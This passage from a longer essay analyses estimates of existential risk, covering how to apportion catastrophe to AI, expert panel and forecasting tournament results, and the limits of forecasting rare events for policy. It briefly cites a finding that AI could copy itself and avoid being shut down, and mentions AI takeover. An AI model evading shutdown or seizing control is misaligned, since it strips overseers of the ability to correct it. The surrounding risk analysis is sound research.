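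Risk from AI in nuclear command is harder to classify. Warning software could report an attack that isn't happening and lead a president to order a launch, without any person or machine wanting to destroy humanity. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as one of five kinds of AI danger, but leaves open whether Ord's 1 in 10 includes it. Since a person gave the order, the case fits best under nuclear war, with a note of how much AI added to the risk. By most estimates, that amount is small. Even if AI were responsible for half of the nuclear specialists' 0.55 percent, that would be under a tenth of the 3 percent that AI specialists gave for AI.

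Classification doesn't settle how much of a disaster to attribute to AI when the disaster needed both AI and something else. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with smoking and drinking. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) describes five imaginary people who died after exposure to several risks. Removing hepatitis C would have saved three of them, and so would removing smoking. Removing both would have saved four, not six, because two of the people could have been saved by removing either risk.

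The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, offers a compromise. It is the average effect of removing a cause, taken over every order in which the causes could be removed one at a time. In the example, removing hepatitis first saves three people, but removing it after smoking saves only one more, so hepatitis gets credit for two deaths. Smoking also gets two, which gives the correct total of four. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) uses the same average to work out how much each of a patient's characteristics contributes to the predicted risk of one cause of death. The number of combinations doubles with each added characteristic, so the paper uses an approximation. Ord's nine rows have only 512 combinations, which a spreadsheet can handle.

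Treating the eight other rows as a single cause is accurate enough for his table as it stands. AI adds 10 percentage points if it is counted first and 9.1 if it is counted last. The average is 9.6 points, or 54 percent of the total, the same as the first-to-strike share.

The Shapley value is more useful for mixed disasters. Suppose that half of Ord's engineered pandemic risk exists only because AI will help people design pathogens. Removing AI would then lower the total by 10.7 points instead of 9.1, and AI's share, measured this way, would rise from 51 to 60 percent. But removing biotechnology would prevent the same AI-assisted pandemics, so they would be fully attributed to both causes. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026), which deals with lung cancer in people exposed to both smoking and asbestos, assigns all the responsibility to a cause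 that acted alone and half to each when both were active. Under that division, AI's first-to-strike share rises from 54 to 58 percent, compared with 62 percent if the mixed pandemics were attributed entirely to AI.

An even split is a convention, and the share it gives AI depends on which causes are counted. An AI-assisted attack needs AI, a laboratory and an attacker who wants to kill everyone. For the same attack, the Shapley value gives AI a half if only AI and the laboratory count as causes, and a third if the attacker counts too.

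AI could also prevent disasters. Some respondents to the 2008 survey wanted crash programmes in AI and nanotechnology partly to counter other catastrophic risks. Suppose that AI will halve every other risk in Ord's table, by speeding up vaccines for example, and that his figures already allow for this. Without AI, the other risks would double, for a combined risk of 16.9 percent. Removing AI would then lower the total by less than one percentage point, from 17.8 to 16.9 percent, a relative reduction of about 5 percent. With AI, it would still be the first cause to strike in 54 percent of catastrophes. If AI reduced the other risks slightly more, a world without it would be more dangerous, even though AI would be the most likely cause of catastrophe in a world with it.

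The 54 percent figure is more useful for someone trying to make AI safer, since that could remove the danger from AI while keeping the protection it offers, and the 5 percent figure is more useful for someone considering a permanent ban.

### The 2026 expert panel

The most recent published share comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel for the chance of a global catastrophe (more than 10 percent of humanity dead within five years, not extinction), either from any cause or directly because of AI. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

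| Median expert | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | – | 15% |
| AI's share of the total by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |

The institute calculated each expert's ratio of AI risk to total risk and took the median of those ratios, instead of dividing one group median by another. Dividing the group medians (10/15) happens to give 67 percent also.

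Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share thought the other main dangers could cause one without AI. This largely repeats the disagreement about mixed cases, and each expert had to decide what counts as "directly caused by AI", the wording used in the question.

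The figures suggest that the experts don't expect AI to do much to reduce other extinction risks. With rapid progress, other causes account for about 5 percentage points of their 15 percent total. With slow progress, they put the risk from AI at 2 percent, or 30 percent of the total, so the total is about 6.7 percent and other causes account for about 4.7 points. If the experts thought better AI would prevent pandemics or wars, the risk from other causes should be lower with rapid progress, unless they also expect AI to make some of those risks worse. This inference is rough because it combines different medians.

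Calculating a single share requires the probability of each scenario, which LEAP doesn't provide. The report on an earlier wave gave a figure as the experts' probability of rapid progress, but *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Somebody who gave rapid progress a 30 percent chance, and expected the panel to be nearly unanimous either way, might reasonably have answered 30 percent or close to zero. The institute has since corrected the wording, but the earlier answers can't be used to weight the scenarios.

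The risk forecasts allow a rough substitute. Without assuming a scenario, the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in September. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a weight of about a quarter on rapid progress would reproduce both figures. With that weight, the risk by 2100 is 4 percent from AI and 8.75 percent from all causes, which makes AI's share about 46 percent. Averaging AI's shares in the two scenarios with the same weights would be a mistake, because catastrophes are more likely under rapid progress and that scenario should therefore count for more.

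AI's share of extinction should be higher than its share of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' figures implied that one in 6 AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 65 others. If an AI catastrophe is ten times as likely as the others to end in extinction, the odds that AI is the cause are ten times as high for extinction as for catastrophe. The 67 percent share of catastrophe, which is odds of 2 to 1, then becomes odds of 20 to 1, or a 95 percent share of extinction. The 30 percent share becomes 81 percent. If the factor is three instead of ten, the shares are 86 and 56 percent.

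### Dividing a total of 15 percent

A reader who has settled on a 15 percent total can divide it among the causes in the same proportions as a published estimate. The table does this for three published estimates, dividing each row by the sum of its column and multiplying by 15, so every column adds up to 15 apart from rounding. For Ord, AI gets 10/19.0 × 15 = 7.9 percentage points. The 2008 column includes the roughly 4 percent left over for causes the questionnaire didn't name. The superforecasters appear twice, with and without the half of their total that they assigned to no cause.

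| Points out of 15 | 2008 survey | Ord | Superforecasters | Superforecasters, named causes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.6 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 12.1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Nanotechnology | 4.0 | Part of "other" | – | – |
| War | 2.9 | 0.08 (nuclear) | 1.1 (nuclear) | 2.4 (nuclear) |
| Climate and other environmental damage | – | 0.16 | – | – |
| Natural causes, including disease | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
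| Other human-made risks | – | 1.6 | – | – |
| Unforeseen or unassigned | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.0 | – |

AI's part of the same 15 percent ranges from 3.6 to 12.1 percentage points. Using the tournament experts' estimates instead, with their unassigned risk included, gives 7.3 points, close to Ord's figure. In the 2008 column, nanotechnology would be the largest single danger, which hardly anyone now believes.

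Scaling also assumes that anyone with a higher total estimate considers every cause riskier by the same factor. For the superforecasters the factor is 15, which raises the nuclear war estimate from 0.074 to 1.1 percent, eleven times the top of the range that the evidence on nuclear winter supports. The estimator should keep causes that have their own evidence within the range it supports, and look for the rest of the 15 percent among the other causes.

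Suppose natural causes stay at their cautious maximum of 0.14 percent, and nuclear war, engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and mirror bacteria at 0.1 percent each. Together they carry about 0.54 percent, and climate change adds almost nothing. Giving unforeseen technologies Ord's full 1 in 30 is generous, since his figure also covers catastrophes that people survive. The risk from AI must then be

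1 − 0.85 / (0.9946 × 0.9667) = 11.6 percent,

and without any unforeseen risk it must be 14.5 percent. Both are more than twice the top of the 0.5 to 5 percent range for extinction by AI. By the first-to-strike rule, AI's share of the 15 percent would be between about three quarters and nearly all of it.

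## Checking an estimate that cannot be scored for decades

Anyone checking a forecast of extinction by 2100 before that year has to rely on indirect evidence, starting with the same forecasters' record on questions that already have answers.

### The short-range record

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to results AI systems later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

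| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A 9 percent forecast isn't refuted when the event happens. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to put down to luck, and the experts were closer every time. The same fast progress lay behind all four, so they are better counted as a single surprise, which favours the experts by somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1, because the experts' forecasts would imply a 0.2 percent chance of all of them happening and the superforecasters'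 a 0.003 percent chance.

The specialists did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

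Over all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile, so knowledge or practice does help. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and the formulas do well on both.

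Short-range forecasting scores can't show that a low estimate of extinction is right, because a world heading for catastrophe in 2070 and a safe one may look much the same in 2025. For example, a formula that always predicts no change gives every disaster a probability of zero, yet it will score very well until the first disaster.

The institute found no link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so a forecaster's accuracy does not indicate which long-run estimate to prefer. A reader who trusts the experts more on extinction because they predicted AI benchmarks better is assuming that people who judge the speed of AI well also judge its danger well. That extra trust would change the estimate only modestly in any case. Giving the two groups equal weight puts the mean probability of extinction by AI at 1.7 percent, and giving the experts three times as much weight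 puts it at 2.3 percent.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. Some people also said in advance how news would change their estimates. In the institute's 2023 project, the sceptics gave about a 1 percent chance to the METR finding described earlier, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of AI risk from 0.1 to 1 percent.

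Sceptics may put the risk at 0.1 percent and see a 1 percent chance of a finding that would raise their estimate to 1 percent. If the finding never comes, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09 percent, since 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.09 is roughly 0.1. Committing to these numbers in advance gives outsiders something to check. If the finding arrives and the sceptics stay at 0.1 percent, their estimate never depended on the evidence they named.

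### How many forecasts a real test would need

A forecaster can be excellent on ordinary questions and still overestimate tiny risks by a factor of thousands. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) works out how hard this error would be to detect.

In one thought experiment, forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so would overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. The two differ on only 1 question in 100. If *ε* is the 1 percent floor and a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, the average gap between the two scores is proportional to *ε*². Luck gives each person's scores a variance of about 0.1 per question,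 however small *ε* is. The number of questions needed to tell the two apart therefore grows as 1/*ε*⁴, which is on the order of a hundred million for a 1 percent floor. With the Brier score, based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome, it grows as 1/*ε*⁶, which is on the order of a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that systematic overestimation of rare risks is empirically undetectable, because they calculate the number of questions needed as if the two people answered different ones. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. If every question concerned an event with a true probability under 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. Someone who gave 1 percent to each of 300 unrelated events and saw none happen would have reason to suspect the forecasts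 were too high, since the chance of that is only 5 percent if they were right.

Asking a thousand questions about unlikely events would take a lot of work but is feasible, and the Forecasting Research Institute says it is developing methods for low-probability forecasts. The harder problem is whether skill on those questions would carry over to other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody should believe a forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, even if that forecaster has a superb record on elections. A good record on rare political or financial events might be just as weak a reason to trust a forecast of extinction by AI.

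### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's judgement because the outcome is not yet known. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes how organisers split skilled forecasters into separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median answer. Closer predictions win bigger prizes. If the others are competent and have worked hard, a forecaster's best guess at their answer should be the forecaster's own best guess at the truth.

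If forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other, they may all settle on a lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody would gain by changing their answer alone in any of these cases. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same number, then 500 million is the only winning answer.

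Forecasters also have an incentive to ignore private knowledge, since an article that the other group hasn't seen can't affect that group's median. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other side has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams help less when a forecaster has seen the same facts as everyone else but thinks the others are misreading them.

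The method did well in two trials. In one, forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group that had no accuracy incentive. In the other, superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the resulting recommendations held up under later scrutiny. In both trials, research could bring forecasters closer to the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can do so for extinction by AI, and they add that future contestants can now agree on the tournament's published medians without effort.

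The tournament used the method for questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those who predicted these groups' answers best gave lower probabilities of both extinction by AI and an AI catastrophe by 2100. For catastrophe, Hadshar reports a median of 3 percent among the best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, compared with 12 percent among all AI experts. The difference was small among superforecasters, with 1.82 percent for the best scorers and 2.13 percent for the whole group.

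One explanation is that people with better judgement see less danger. The other, mentioned earlier, is that superforecasters know one another well. The second explanation fits the fact that they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' forecasts.

People also tend to assume that others think as they do. In the journal version of the results, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Anyone who predicts the group's view from their own will score well if they are near the median, whichever side is right about AI.

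The scoring rule could matter too. If prizes depend on squared distance from a group's answer, as the 2021 paper proposes, a contestant unsure about that answer would lose little by guessing far too low. When the true median is 0.38 percent, a guess of zero misses by 0.38 points and a guess of 3 percent misses by 2.62, so the penalty for the higher guess is nearly 50 times as large.

Participants with high reciprocal scores also gave lower risks, but those who were most accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not, which suggests that the two measures capture different skills. This is a good reason to give the top scorers' figures only slightly more weight than anyone else's.

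### Percent or odds

In the survey that ran alongside the tournament, 912 college graduates estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave their estimates as "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000). The medians below come from the tournament report, as quoted by the blogger titotal in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

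| Extinction by 2100 | Asked in percent | Asked as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

titotal blames anchoring, the pull of whatever number a person has just seen or has in mind. "1 in X" suggests lotteries and lightning, while a percentage suggests something between 1 and 100. The follow-up changed two things at once, the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed.

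At least one set of answers must be wildly wrong, and the lower set fails an easy check. It puts the risk from all causes at one in 15 million, about 600 times smaller than the superforecasters' figure for natural causes other than disease, which is among the best-supported numbers in the field. No check this simple rules out the percentage answers, but they could still be wrong. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events and that the tournament's numbers may be too high or too low.

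Specialists and practised forecasters also disagree widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts for extinction by AI by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. A quarter of the superforecasters gave more than about 1 percent, and another quarter gave almost zero. The disagreement is wider over shorter periods, and titotal describes AI experts' five-year forecasts ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

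False modesty can push estimates up. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes, being asked for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that it won't happen, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 0.007 percent. Ed has confused knowing little about an event with the event being fairly likely.

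Long chains of reasoning can push probability estimates down, as Carlsmith's six steps may have done. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had an even chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5^6 is 1.6 percent). Trump won the nomination. Silver had not accounted for the fact that surviving one stage made Trump more likely to survive the next.

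A few of the tournament's participants answered exactly zero. They may consider extinction impossible, or they may just not have wanted to type a figure like 0.00001 percent. The difference hardly affects a median, but a logarithmic score gives a zero an infinite penalty if the event happens. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this pushes unsure forecasters who care about their score towards the top of their range. A survey can avoid the ambiguity by asking for both a percentage and a "1 in X" figure and having respondents correct any pair that doesn't match.

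### Matching the number to its use

How accurate an estimate must be depends on its use. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), a working paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, distinguishes three uses. Predicting a catastrophe, for example to compare the costs and benefits of preventing it, requires an accurate probability. Setting priorities requires only ranking the risks correctly. Coordinating people requires even less accuracy, since they may agree on a course of action once they accept an upper or lower limit on the probability. Problems arise when people use a number for a purpose it wasn't made for, as they did with the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year.

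Ranges convey uncertainty better than single numbers but are easier to misuse. Rowe and Beard cite a study that put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.001 to 7 percent, with 90 percent confidence. Over the 74 years to 2100, that range compounds to between 0.07 and 99.5 percent. Policymakers and journalists tend either to pick one number from such a range or to conclude that nobody knows anything and drop the subject. Rowe and Beard argue that an upper limit this high is itself a reason to pay attention.

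A forecast can change the thing it describes. If people overestimate a danger, they may work harder to prevent it, which makes it less likely. Most estimates assume, usually implicitly, that roughly today's level of effort will continue. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give very different figures if only one of them expects governments to respond strongly to early AI accidents.

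Beard and Rowe's recommendations include ranking methods by quality, eliciting expert opinion more systematically, and reporting the assessor's confidence alongside the probability. They published a fuller review with James Fox in 2020. Seth Baum replied that the methods that give better results generally take more work, and that only some decisions about these risks need a probability.

### Whether governments should act on these numbers

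Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that estimates of extinction by AI are too unreliable to be useful for policy. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar past events or with a trusted theory, and both exist for asteroids. The two argue that the comparisons offered for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, have little to do with whether people will build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it. That leaves personal judgement, and the written reasons from the tournament seemed to them much like ordinary speculation.

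They also make a political argument, that a democratic government that limits what people may do owes them a reason they could accept, and "forecasters said 3 percent" isn't one. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm people who benefit from such models. They also think the numbers mislead the officials who hear them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

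Karger answers, in the same interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that officials rely on forecasts anyway. Anyone who holds a hearing on AI risk assumes the risk is big enough to matter, usually without saying how big. Published numbers let people state where they disagree, much as economists' surveys of inflation expectations have done since the 1960s.

A little algebra makes the point sharper. Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe, *r* the fraction of that chance a policy would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens and *C* the cost of the policy. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if

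*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a rule costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by AI. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, the rule is worth its cost when that risk is above 0.0125 percent, or 1 in 8,000. Someone who rejects the rule on grounds of cost, even without naming a probability, must think that the risk is lower than that or that the rule would remove less than a tenth of it.

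This calculation also worries Narayanan and Kapoor. When the loss is this large, almost any *p* justifies almost any policy, so a guess of 1 percent could lead governments to halt AI development on very thin evidence. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the experts' 3 percent are both far above the threshold, so the choice between them doesn't affect the decision, which depends instead on the size and sign of *r*. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which would make *r* negative.

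Englander, commenting under the essay, objects that if nobody can say how large the risk is, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would make it worse. He accepts the essay's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and asks that they also help if the risk is high. The essay's reply, given in advance, is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle is reasonable for deciding who has to argue first, but it isn't evidence about the risk.

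The two sides are closer than they may appear. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing, and they praise the tournament for including the reasoning behind its forecasts. Karger concedes that an official can do little with an unexplained number and is better served by an analyst who explains the mechanisms. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, makes the limited claim that better forecasts would be very valuable even if they improved planning only one to five years ahead.

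Narayanan and Kapoor's broader position has developed since. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the view of it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) called advanced AI transformative and took seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. The three expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect its effects to spread only as fast as people and organisations change. They want resilience, the ability of society to withstand harm, to become the central defence.

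Resilience is a good strategy for people who distrust the probabilities, because hospitals that can handle a pandemic are useful whether the chance of an engineered one is 0.01 or 1 percent. It should help a good deal against AI-assisted pathogens or attacks on power grids, but much less against an AI system that has already taken control of the institutions meant to respond. How well people can plan without a probability therefore depends on which danger they are worried about.

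### Judging "a 1 in 6 chance"

Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 has spread well beyond his book. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* mentions that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh used it in a speech, and suggests that the number is persuasive because 1 in 100 is easy to ignore and 1 in 3 might cause panic or sound like raving. A reader who sees such a number in the press can judge it in six steps.

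1. Find who said it, and about what. Ord, one person, judged in 2020 that humanity had about a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120. Extinction is only part of that.

2. Convert it to the outcome and deadline in the headline. If a quarter of AI takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimated, and Ord's other rows stay as they are, his table gives about 11 percent over a century. At a constant yearly risk, that is about 8 percent by 2100, or 1 in 12. Even this is too high for extinction alone, because the other rows also include disasters that people survive.

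3. See how much of it rests on evidence that someone else could check. About 98 percent of the risk in Ord's table comes from AI, engineered pandemics and his two catch-all rows, where the estimates are mostly judgement.

4. Look for an estimate from different people using a different method. The 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by 2100 were 1 percent from the superforecasters and 6 percent from the experts.

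5. Put it in the other format and see whether it still seems believable. Here the format is unlikely to be the problem, since Ord wrote his estimates as "1 in X", the form that produced tiny answers from the public, and still arrived at a high total.

6. Ask whether the uncertainty would change the decision. Ord allows for an error of a factor of three either way, which is roughly 5 to 50 percent. Anywhere in that range, research on prevention is worth paying for. A permanent ban on a technology is a different matter, and depends more on whether the ban would work.

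An accurate news report would say that one philosopher put the chance of human extinction or some other permanent ruin at about 1 in 6 over a century. It would add that groups of forecasters asked only about extinction have put the chance at between 1 and 6 percent by 2100.
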